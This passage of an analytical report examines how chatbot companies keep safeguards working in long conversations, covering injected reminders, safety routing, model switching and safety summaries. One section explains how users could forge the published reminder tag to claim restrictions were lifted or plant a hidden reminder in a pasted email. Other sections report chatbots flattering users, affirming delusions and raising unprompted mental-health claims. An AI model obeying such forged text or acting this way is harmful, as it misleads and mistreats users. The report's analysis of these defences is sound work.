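| Shnaidman | A system-level instruction to disregard the user's earlier pressure | Recovery in 2 of 14 combinations |

*Drift No More?* measured how far a model drifted from its goal at each turn by comparing its next-word probabilities with those of a reference model that kept to the goal. Simple reminders reliably reduced the drift. That is a good sign for reminders in general, but a model can stay close to its goal and still give a harmful response when the user's goal is itself the problem.

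The last two rows deserve the most weight. Wang and colleagues repeated the exact instruction at the best possible moment, and it still failed in some sessions. A late instruction did even worse against Shnaidman's scripted pressure, and only removing the pressure from the text reliably undid its effect.

Together, the results suggest that a reminder can keep a rule in force but is poor at undoing an influence that is still in the conversation. Anthropic describes its reminders in terms of Claude keeping its instructions, which is the easier task. But in the conversations that worry people most, the reminder would have to undo an influence. If a chatbot has agreed for 80 turns that its user has discovered a secret law of physics, all of that agreement is still in the text when the reminder arrives.

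There is much less evidence on how long a reminder lasts. Gamage's data allow a rough guess for one model, Mistral Large 3, whose compliance with a ban on bullet points fell by more than half in 11 turns. If compliance falls at the same rate after a reminder, the rule would need repeating within about ten turns, and a reminder that first appears at turn 100 would come far too late. Failures in that test rose with the amount of text, so a company would do better to schedule reminders by tokens than by turns. Both points are based on formatting rules, and safety training may hold up for longer.

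The pilot by Liu, Zheng and colleagues comes closest to testing a safety reminder. It compared periodic prompts with a single instruction and with none, but it covered 27 conversations of 12 turns, so it can't show how well reminders work in chats of several hundred turns.

### How reminders go wrong

Users complained about Claude's reminder through much of the second half of 2025, mainly on forums such as Reddit. Some said Claude turned cold partway through a long chat, or suggested without being asked that they might be mentally unwell. Others argued with Claude about a message they had never written. These accounts are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, so they show that the failures happened but not how often.

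The sudden changes of tone happen because a chat drifts gradually, while a reminder is inserted all at once. Over 100 turns, a chat may have become affectionate, full of emojis and quick to praise. Then, from one message to the next, the model receives new instructions against flattery and emojis. The further the chat has drifted, the bigger the change. Some of this change is intended, but a person who has come to rely on the chat may feel that their companion has been replaced.

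In the August 2025 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to criticise dubious theories, but also to be "natural, warm, and empathetic" in emotional conversations. A reminder that repeats only the first kind of rule shifts the balance towards criticism, which can make the change in Claude's tone larger than necessary. More recent prompts may also cause a sudden change, because Anthropic now tells Claude that shorter replies are safer "if the conversation feels risky or off". A user could mistake that change for the effect of a reminder.

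#### Unasked-for comments on mental health

Part of the difficulty is that small error rates add up over a long chat. Suppose a reminder about psychosis accompanies 100 messages, and the model wrongly raises the subject in only one reply out of 5,000. Over 100 replies, the chance that it does so at least once is about 2%. Now suppose there are 10,000 long chats, that the user is losing touch with reality in 100 of them, and that the model raises the subject in 80 of those. It would also raise it in about 198 of the other 9,900. Roughly seven in ten of the people told they might be unwell would not be losing touch with reality.

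These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the condition is rare and the warning is frequent. People who write fiction with a chatbot or work on an unconventional theory are especially likely to trigger the warning, because their text resembles what the rule describes. The August 2025 prompt also included an instruction for Claude to stay alert for growing detachment "even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking", which encourages suspicion of ordinary chats.

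However, not every complaint identifies an error. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may be just as offended by the suggestion as someone who is well. In the experiment by Sterna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Instant recognised a clinical problem but never advised the simulated user to step away, which no user would have complained about. A company that tuned its reminder only to reduce complaints could end up with a chatbot that also fails to give that advice.

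#### Arguments about the reminder

When a reminder is inserted into the user's message, the model can mistake it for something the user wrote and respond to instructions the user has never seen. If the user asks what is going on, the model may quote or discuss the reminder, and the conversation turns to Claude's rules. Each turn spent on this adds text about rules and suspicion to the history and leaves less room for what the user came to talk about.

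Part of the remedy is to tell the model in advance who writes the reminders, as Anthropic now does. On its January 2026 page, Anthropic marks the passages that changed since the 24 November 2025 version, including the explanation of the reminder's purpose. The sentence saying that Anthropic adds text to the end of the person's message is unmarked, so it was probably already there in November.

#### Forged reminders

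Users can forge these reminders. Anthropic publishes the tag's name, long_conversation_reminder, so a user can end a message with that tag and write anything inside it, such as a claim that Anthropic has lifted Claude's restrictions for the session. Claude receives genuine and forged reminders in the same place, and the published prompts give it no password or signature to tell them apart.

Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values, so Claude can treat any reminder that does either as fake, whatever its label. A fake that adds restrictions passes this test, but it does less damage because the user mostly makes their own chat worse. The exception is when the text comes from somebody else. A person who pastes in an email containing a hidden "reminder" could find Claude treating them as unstable and have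 no idea why.

The defence also gives Claude some reason to be wary of genuine reminders. In the January prompt, Anthropic advised caution about tagged text if it encouraged Claude to act against its values. By June, it advised caution in general, "especially if" the text did so. The broader wording covers more forgeries, but it also covers genuine reminders, which are tagged text in the user's message too.

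Moving reminders out of the user's message would largely solve this. People using a finished chatbot can write only in the user's part of the conversation, so they can't produce a message that the software marks as coming from the system. The developer feature of August 2026 is therefore a better channel for reminders, whether or not it saves money.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaints of 2025 in public. Its later prompts do contain wording that bears on them:

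| Prompt | Wording on mental health and on raising concerns |
|---|---|
| 5 August 2025, Opus 4.1 | Share concerns openly; stay alert for growing detachment from reality |
| 18 January 2026, Opus 4.5 | Reasonable disagreement with Claude is not detachment from reality; no safety-assessment questions in a suspected crisis |
| 9 June 2026, Fable 5 | No claims about anyone's mental state; no diagnosis the person has not named; no going back over the conversation when raising a concern |
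| 24 July 2026, Opus 5 | No diagnosis; no going back over the conversation; a person's wellbeing comes before the task in a crisis |
| 9 November 2026, Opus 5 | As in July, with the rule on safety-assessment questions back, and no quoting of the user's messages unless asked |

The sentence on reasonable disagreement addresses one of the complaints almost exactly, because it stops Claude from treating an argument as a symptom. It is unmarked on the January page, so it was probably in place by late November 2025, within months of the complaints, and every 2026 prompt in the table keeps it. The instruction not to go back over the conversation would similarly cut short exchanges in which Claude lists a user's earlier messages as evidence against them.

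The changes between prompts look more like adjustments to individual models than a company softening its chatbot step by step in response to its users. The strict rule against claims about anyone's mental state is in the Fable prompts of June and September but not in the Opus prompts of July and November. The rule against safety-assessment questions is in the January prompt, absent in June and July, and back in November.

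Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that their replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It wrote that updates to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. Some of the new wording in June may therefore be a response to the company's own tests.

The Fable prompts also tell Claude not to name a condition that the user hasn't mentioned, but to share its concerns openly when it notices signs of mania or psychosis, and doing both is difficult. Claude can do so by describing what the person has said and suggesting they talk to a doctor or someone they trust. That reply is more careful than the one users complained about, but only a test could show whether the model replies this way 200 turns into a conversation.

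### No published measurement

Anthropic does not appear to have published any measurement of how the reminder affects harmful replies, false alarms or user satisfaction. The closest evidence is its statement that updates to the standing prompt largely dealt with the worse replies about suicide and self-harm in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This makes it more plausible that written instructions affect safety, but it doesn't show that repeating them late in a chat has any added effect.

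Outside researchers are poorly placed to fill the gap. Many test Claude through the developer interface, where Anthropic notes that its prompt updates for the apps do not apply. Peart and colleagues ran their models without any system prompt, so Claude Opus 5 got its fairly good results in their test without the app's instructions. Researchers could measure the effect of the reminder's wording by adding the text that users captured to the end of the last message in a set of long test conversations and comparing the replies with and without it. They could not measure the effect of the trigger, which determines who gets the reminder and when, because only Anthropic can see it.

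## Switching sensitive messages to another model

Safety routing sends sensitive messages to a different model, whereas an injected reminder changes the text that the original model reads. OpenAI began testing safety routing in ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Some users noticed the test before the company told them about it.

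### How the routing worked

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, came with a router, software that sent easy questions to a fast chat model and harder ones to a reasoning model. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would soon also handle conversations in which OpenAI's system detected signs of "acute distress". It would pass them to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had picked.

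OpenAI preferred reasoning models because they spend longer working through the context before they answer. It also trains them with deliberative alignment, in which a model learns its written safety rules and reasons about them before replying. OpenAI said that in its tests, these models applied the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts, messages written to get around a model's safeguards.

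OpenAI described those results in general terms, without mentioning distress or conversation length. Someone in despair is usually not trying to outwit the chatbot, so resistance to manipulation may help little, and consistency is more relevant. A model that goes over its rules in its intermediate text places them just before the reply, much as an injected reminder does, so it may matter less that the system prompt is 100,000 tokens back. That is a reasonable guess about long chats, but OpenAI didn't make this argument or test it in the announcement.

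Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. By his account, the process goes like this:

1. The user picks a model, such as GPT-4o, and sends a message.
2. OpenAI's system checks whether the conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics".
3. If it does, a reasoning model or a GPT-5 model designed for such topics may write the reply, in the same chat.
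4. The switch is temporary and applies to that message, so the chosen model answers the next one unless the system switches again.
5. ChatGPT tells the user which model is active if the user asks.

The trigger had widened since the announcement, from acute distress to anything sensitive or emotional. Users have to suspect a switch before they would ask about one, and a person in a crisis is probably the least likely to wonder which model is replying.

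OpenAI's preference for reasoning models lasted about a month. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and said it now handled sensitive messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The router then began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or GPT-5 Auto, the setting that lets the router choose. OpenAI's reason was speed. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer a hard question, which is a long wait for someone in distress. The notes give no figures to support the claim that the two models performed equally well. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an overview from the same month, lists the routing among the company's ordinary safeguards and no longer calls it a test.

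### What users found

The first public reports came on 27 September, a day before Turley's statement. Users had found in the telemetry, the technical data that accompanies each ChatGPT reply, that some replies came from a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The most detailed account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* by a user, Lex (2025), examines 48 exchanges with a persona named Nexus. The telemetry showed that an "autoswitcher" was enabled and had replaced the selected model with gpt-5-chat-safety.

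Few of the messages that Lex quotes seem to express distress. One was "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus," and another asked how the language model's view differed from Nexus's. Lex also compares two near-identical requests. The selected model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex concludes that any personal or emotional wording triggers the switch.

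The data are too limited to support such a broad conclusion, because they come from one person's conversations with one persona, and Lex chose which examples to publish. The two requests differ in their praise and use of a name. They also came at different points in the chat, so if the system reads earlier messages, the history could have caused the switch. Still, the examples are good evidence that the switch could happen without any visible distress, and The Decoder reported that other users had seen similar results. It also described an apparent second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to answer prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

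OpenAI confirmed that it was routing messages on sensitive and emotional topics, and that it did so message by message. Turley's statement does not name either of the models users found or list the triggers. Lex called the routing "undisclosed", which is only partly fair, because OpenAI had announced in early September that it would override people's choice of model. It had not announced when this would start, how broad the trigger would be, or that there would be no notice in the chat.

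Users also disagreed with OpenAI about whether the switch was temporary. On the company's community forum, Serenity, in *[Bug] GPT-4o Keeps Switching to Other Models*, complained of switches during creative writing, and another user replied that once GPT-5 had written a response, the chat would not go back to GPT-4o. This may have been a separate fault. Telling the chatbot to change back, as that user did, may not work, because the product chooses the model and the model may have no control over the choice.

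### Choice, condescension and tone

Paying users objected first that they weren't getting what they had paid for. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater", and reports that users couldn't turn the routing off. *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* describes a user who wanted to lock a chat to GPT-4o and couldn't, and was told by OpenAI's support staff that this was a "safety routing" test. Lex, another user, argued that supplying a different model from the one selected could be a deceptive practice under Australian consumer law, though this is not a legal ruling.

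Many also felt that OpenAI was treating them as fragile. Nield compares this to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. Lex criticised OpenAI by citing a statement its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on 16 September, that the company should treat its adult users like adults. Lex argued that by giving acute distress as its reason for rerouting people, OpenAI was implicitly labelling all of them as possible crisis cases.

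The complaints about tone are harder to separate from the history of GPT-4o. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions. When GPT-5 arrived in August, users attached to GPT-4o found the new model cold, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI made it warmer. The company had restored GPT-4o for paying users who asked for it, but the router then sent some of their most emotional messages to the GPT-5 family, which they had rejected. A single reply in a different voice could also spoil a scene for someone writing fiction.

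These users may have missed something other than empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini through 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, five times each, and scored the 2,100 replies on six measures of psychological safety. The models differed mainly in how they balanced caution and engagement, including how early they detected a crisis and how willing they were to give advice, rather than in empathy. This makes the complaint more understandable, because a model that holds back advice can feel cold even if it acknowledges feelings just as well. But the study compared separate models and did not test switching between them during a conversation, and GPT-5-mini was not the model OpenAI said it was routing people to.

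Turley replied by comparing the switch to OpenAI's existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models. He said the company wanted every answer to match its Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. He didn't offer a way to opt out. There is a case for refusing one, because a person whose delusion GPT-4o has been encouraging has a strong reason to turn off anything that interrupts it. The case for not notifying users is weaker, because a label saying that another model wrote the reply would have answered the complaint about secrecy with little downside, although a distressed user might take it as a judgement on their state of mind.

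### How often would an alarm be right?

Even if OpenAI's detector were very good, it would send some harmless messages to the other model, because the messages it looks for are so rare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company warned that such cases are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially.

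At that rate, 100 messages in every million show such signs. OpenAI does not appear to have published its detector's error rates, but a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other messages illustrates the problem. It would catch 90 of the 100 real cases but also flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

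OpenAI's estimates for two other kinds of message can go through the same calculation, with the same assumed error rates:

| Possible signs of | Share of messages (OpenAI's estimate) | Real cases caught per million messages | Harmless messages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 270 | about 10,000 | 2.6% |
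| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 450 | about 10,000 | 4.3% |

For half the alarms about psychosis or mania to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 11,000. OpenAI likewise explains in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

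How much 10,000 false alarms matter depends on how ChatGPT responds to them. Answering each one with a crisis hotline would make the product unbearable, but most people would hardly notice if ChatGPT only passed their message to another capable model, so far more false alarms are acceptable with routing than with hotline messages. Routing errors mainly affect people who care which model answers. In autumn 2025, these were often GPT-4o users who wrote emotionally, and an imperfect detector was also most likely to flag their messages.

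Some switches that users reported as errors may have been correct by OpenAI's standards. Switching models after Lex's affectionate remark to Nexus is a mistake if the detector is meant to catch only distress, but it may be correct if the detector is also meant to catch emotional attachment to the chatbot, which OpenAI counts as a separate safety concern. If so, users and OpenAI disagree about which messages should trigger a switch, and a more accurate detector would not settle that.

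### Warning signs spread over many messages

OpenAI's two figures for psychosis and mania also give a rough idea of how many of the affected users' messages would stay with the original model under message-by-message switching. These people make up 0.07% of users, and messages showing possible signs make up 0.01% of all messages. If they send about as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a possible sign. The original model would answer the other six, even if the detector were perfect. If they send more messages than average, the share showing signs is smaller still.

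Some of those six messages may be dangerous only in context. Peart and colleagues describe a test vignette in which a user who has lost their job asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. The connection is fairly easy to see when both remarks are in one message. If 40 turns of help with a job application separate them, the message about bridges looks like a tourist's question.

The system could decide on a "per-message basis", as Turley put it, and still take the whole conversation into account each time. In the September announcement, OpenAI said its router chose between models "based on the conversation context", which suggests that it read at least some of the history. But OpenAI did not say how far back the router read or whether the sensitive-topic check worked in the same way.

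Even a detector that reads the whole chat may miss signs of risk. Peart and colleagues report a study of suicide risk in which researchers gave three assistants the same user messages in different arrangements. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of conversations when each message arrived separately, and in 87.5% when a single prompt combined them all. In a five-turn conversation, where the assistants had the earlier messages in their context, the rate was only 50.0%. The assistants could read the earlier messages but mostly failed to connect them, and a detector built on a similar model might fail in the same way unless its developers trained it specifically to make those connections.

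By May 2026 OpenAI was addressing this weakness in other ways. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries and better training for the model that is already answering, but does not mention switching to another model.

### What became of the router

In December 2025 several reports said that OpenAI had withdrawn the router for most of its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* largely confirm this. On 11 December, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. GPT-5.2 Instant would answer them by default, and they could still select a reasoning model manually.

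The notes don't mention sensitive messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, the change affected hundreds of millions of people and also ended the forwarding of messages that showed psychological distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. Paying Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

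The main reasons for the withdrawal were commercial, which shows that a safeguard can be lost when it shares a system with a feature that no longer makes business sense. OpenAI told *Wired* that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because they didn't want to wait for reasoning models. The router was also expensive because it increased the use of those models. Altman had said that it raised the share of free users who used them from under 1% to 7%, and of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

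Free users may have lost less than this suggests. Since October, the router had been sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, and from December a newer version, GPT-5.2 Instant, answered them by default. If the newer model was at least as good, routing would have made little difference. People who had chosen GPT-4o had more to lose from the end of routing, but they were paying customers, and The Decoder reports that paying customers kept it.

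OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would also retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February, while leaving developers' access unchanged for the time being. It retired GPT-5 Instant the same day. Users had complained most about being moved away from GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Instant was the model OpenAI had been moving them to. OpenAI did not name a new model for sensitive messages in its later model notes, which run to August 2026.

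It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models for sensitive messages. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the practice for paying users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, around the middle of 2026 people could turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking on or off, but that setting concerned reasoning and may not have controlled switching for safety. OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, covers thinking levels, what happens when a user reaches a limit, and extra checks on risky biology and cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6, but does not mention emotional messages. OpenAI may have dropped the switch once its default models improved, or it may still switch models unannounced, as it did for a time in September 2025. Users could check the telemetry again, but finding no switch in a few chats would prove little.

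### Anthropic's switching by topic

Anthropic also moves some messages to another model, for a different reason. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged the model capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If one flags a request about offensive hacking techniques, certain kinds of biology or a few areas of AI development, a model from the less capable Opus family answers instead. Attempts to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its output can also trigger the switch. Flagged biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

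The two systems differ in almost every practical detail:

| | OpenAI's safety routing, autumn 2025 | Anthropic's switching for Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect the user | To stop people misusing the model |
| Trigger | Distress, then sensitive and emotional topics | Specific technical subjects |
| Duration | One message | The rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back |
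| How the user finds out | By asking | A notice, and a label on the reply |
| Opting out | None | A setting that pauses the chat when a request is flagged |

If the user turns the setting off, Fable still won't answer the flagged request, but they can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes much the same arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with older Opus models as the fallback.

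Conversation length does not trigger a switch in Anthropic's system, but earlier messages can. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and the earlier conversation, so a user who switches back to Fable at turn 50 may set off the classifier again because of a request made at turn 5. Anthropic suggests editing the old message. The system is inconvenient for a biologist, but it shows that a company can check the full context, which OpenAI's routing would need to do to catch risk spread over many turns.

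Switching models partway through a long chat also loses the prompt cache, so the new model has to process the entire conversation from the start. Anthropic gives users a credit to cover this cost when its safeguards cause the switch.

Anthropic's rule that the new model keeps the conversation seems better suited to distress than OpenAI's rule, because it would cover the six messages in seven that show no sign of trouble. But each false alarm would matter far more, because it would affect the rest of the chat. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, and if errors were independent, a chat with 200 harmless messages would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^200), so most chats of that length would end up permanently with the other model. A company could require several alarms before switching permanently, which would be close to judging the conversation as a whole.

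In its system prompt for Opus 5 of 24 July 2026, Anthropic says that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. It also tells the model how to explain the switch to confused users. OpenAI does not appear to have released a comparable figure for its routing.

### Routing or a better model?

No published test appears to separate the effect of the routing from that of a better default model. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations, but it attributed the drop mainly to its update of GPT-5. The tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compare the 15 August and 3 October versions of the default model, so they measure how much the model improved but not whether the router sent it the right messages. The estimates from real ChatGPT traffic are harder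 to attribute to one change. OpenAI lists the re-routing of sensitive conversations alongside the model update, wider access to hotlines and break reminders, all of which were in place or being introduced at around the same time.

In their replay experiment, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o's old conversations to a newer model, GPT-5.4, which is roughly what a router does when it switches models partway through a chat. GPT-5.4 produced far fewer delusional replies in these conversations than GPT-4o did, but it discouraged self-harm less reliably when more of the old conversation came first. These results are indirect evidence that switching models can help, though a switch late in a very long chat probably achieves less than an early one.

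That experiment had no detector, because the researchers gave every selected stretch to the new model. A direct test would run the same long conversations with the old model alone, with the old model and the router, and with the new model alone. Comparing the first two would measure the benefit of routing, and comparing the last two would show how much the router missed. OpenAI had all three setups in its product in October 2025, when paying users could still choose GPT-4o, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

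## Tracking risk over a whole conversation and between conversations

When a router acts on one message at a time, the model handling the rest of the chat and all later chats may never connect the warning signs. To address this, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, including late in long chats. In May 2026 it announced safety summaries, which also work between conversations. Anthropic has instructed Claude to judge certain conversations as a whole. All of these measures leave the chat open, and the user sees only a different reply.

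### Retraining the default model

Before the update of 3 October 2025, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing sensitive conversations and the replies it wants in them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. OpenAI used the guides to train and score the model. It published three kinds of result in a post on 27 October. An addendum to GPT-5's technical documentation, released the same day, has more exact scores for two of the areas.

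| Area | Acceptable replies, August model | Acceptable replies, October model | Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.273 | 0.926 | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.77 | 0.91 | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 | 42% | 80% |

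A grading model produced the scores in the second and third columns from more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The clinicians rated about 1,800 replies in all.

The mental health score rose most and needs the most careful interpretation. Unacceptable replies fell from about 73% to 7%, a 90% drop, while the clinicians found a drop of only 39%. Part of the gap arises because the first comparison starts from the August GPT-5 and the clinicians' comparison starts from GPT-4o. The choice of test cases probably matters too. OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the tests focus on the old model's weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses would score well on them even if it failed just as often elsewhere. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent typical traffic.

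The clinicians are a useful check on the grading model, but they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. Two raters who each failed half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. Such disagreement usually hides a difference between two models rather than creating a false one, provided the raters don't know which model wrote each reply. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew this.

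For long chats, OpenAI built a new test set of conversations based on real situations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. In conversations that asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, it found that the October model was safer and held up better as the chat got longer. The text of the post doesn't say how many turns the conversations had or define "reliability". A model that gives an acceptable reply 95% of the time would lapse at least once in 64% of 20-turn chats (1 − 0.95^20), if its lapses were independent. The 95% figure is therefore much less reassuring if OpenAI scored individual replies than if it scored whole conversations.

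### How a safety summary works

Retraining can help a model connect remarks within one chat, but not remarks from a chat it can no longer access. On 14 May 2026 OpenAI announced safety summaries for this purpose. These are short, factual notes about earlier warning signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, written by a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time", but doesn't give a number of days. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI says they are not meant for personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation it should cover and how long it should remain relevant.

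An invented case shows the intended effect. On Monday evening, a man has a 40-turn conversation with ChatGPT, asking for help with a letter to his landlord, a budget and a recipe. He also mentions that his former partner will regret leaving him and that he has been sitting in his car outside her flat. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks when evening classes at the local college finish and which exit most students use.

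1. After Monday's remarks, the safety model writes a note: the user is angry with a former partner, has said she will regret leaving, and reports waiting outside her home.
2. OpenAI stores the note for a limited time. The landlord, the budget and the recipe are left out.
3. On Thursday the system connects the question about the college with the note and supplies the note to ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT, which OpenAI has trained to use such notes, declines to help him work out where students leave the building. It turns the conversation to the breakup and to people he could talk to.
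5. If he had asked how to poach an egg, the note would have stayed out of the chat.

Without the note, almost any chatbot would answer the Thursday question, because it looks like a prospective student's question. An ordinary compaction summary could easily keep the budget and leave out the car. Chen found that the model writing a summary matters more than the model reading it, so it makes sense to use a specialist model as the writer.

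The third step is the hardest. Thursday's question looks suspicious only alongside the note, so the system must compare the two to tell that the note is relevant. OpenAI could use a classifier to check each new message against the person's notes, or load any recent note at the start of a chat and let the model decide whether it matters. A classifier might miss the connection, and loading every recent note would bring Monday's anger into the conversation about eggs. OpenAI has not said which method it uses.

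### What the May 2026 figures leave out

OpenAI tested these changes on conversations that imitated high-risk situations in which the danger became clear gradually. It measured how often the model gave the safe reply it wanted, and reported these improvements:

| Where the warning signs appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

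The announcement has no baselines, and "improved by 50%" can mean at least three things. If the earlier model answered safely in 40% of the tests, a relative gain of 50% would bring it to 60%, a gain of 50 percentage points would bring it to 90%, and halving the failures would bring it to 70%. On either of the first two readings, the earlier model can't have answered more than two thirds of the long suicide and self-harm tests safely, because the new score would then be above 100%.

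OpenAI could report 95% reliability in long conversations in October and a large improvement the following May, and both could be true, because the tests were probably very different. Its published example from October involved people asking for self-harm instructions, a request that is dangerous on its own. The May tests also included requests that are dangerous only because of earlier remarks.

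OpenAI also didn't say how many conversations it ran, how long they were, or who or what judged the replies. Because the update combined new training with the summaries, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain across conversations comes from the summaries. OpenAI could probably separate the two effects, since it compared ordinary chats with and without summaries and found broadly comparable quality and no meaningful preference among users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a natural place for the missing figures.

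OpenAI scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. If the scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, the share of evaluations that found a factual fault was between about one in six, if every fault took off four points, and two in three, if every fault took off one point. OpenAI calls the notes "generally accurate", but a note that is highly relevant and slightly wrong can do more damage than one that is off the subject.

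### Anthropic's instruction to judge the whole conversation

Anthropic uses written rules for part of the same problem. In a passage on weapons in its system prompt for Opus 5 of 9 November 2026, it tells Claude to judge "the cumulative output of the conversation rather than each turn in isolation". If the pieces together amount to a weapon design or an attack plan, Claude should stop, even if each step seemed small. It should also stop when a summary of an earlier session shows that it has already been helping, because "past assistance is not authorization". This last rule matters after compaction, when a model might take a summary of its own earlier help as a sign that someone had approved the project.

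Under other rules in the prompt, a single remark can restrict the rest of the conversation. Once a person shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific diet or exercise numbers for the rest of the conversation. After refusing a request on child-safety grounds, it should treat everything that follows with extreme caution. On mental health, Anthropic gives a vaguer instruction, asking Claude to stay alert to problems that become clear only as a conversation develops.

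Specific rules are easier to apply at turn 200 than a general instruction to be vigilant, because the model has to check for only one thing. But, like the long-conversation reminder, they all depend on the judgement of the model that has been writing the replies. They also apply only to what is in that model's context, so a remark made on Monday would not affect a chat on Thursday unless Claude's memory carried it over. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test of these rules.

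### What outside researchers found

Most outside tests compare models from different companies, and few compare a product before and after an update. These tests are therefore better evidence that OpenAI's models improved than of how much they improved.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) did test GPT-4o and GPT-5 inside ChatGPT itself. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns that began with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscience, with another model playing the user. For half of the conversations, research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the other half went through the developer interface. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This behaviour included flattery and treating delusions as fact. The result supports the finding by OpenAI's clinicians of an improvement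 over GPT-4o, although GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back.

The same experiment gives reason for caution about most of the other evidence. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the developer interface as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the developer interface. One developer version reversed its behaviour within two months. Tests that don't use the finished product can therefore overstate or understate how badly a chatbot behaves.

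Nicholls and colleagues provide an accidental before-and-after comparison. In September 2025, before GPT-5 Instant received its October update, a researcher played the user in a 116-turn ChatGPT conversation about a simulated reality. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping to log evidence that reality was a simulation. The team then gave the same history to GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI released that December, and to Claude Opus 4.5. Both intervened more strongly as the history grew, and sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies so that the change would not feel like a betrayal. Long histories can thus help a model that treats them as evidence. However, this was one conversation, and the team tested the other two models through the developer interface.

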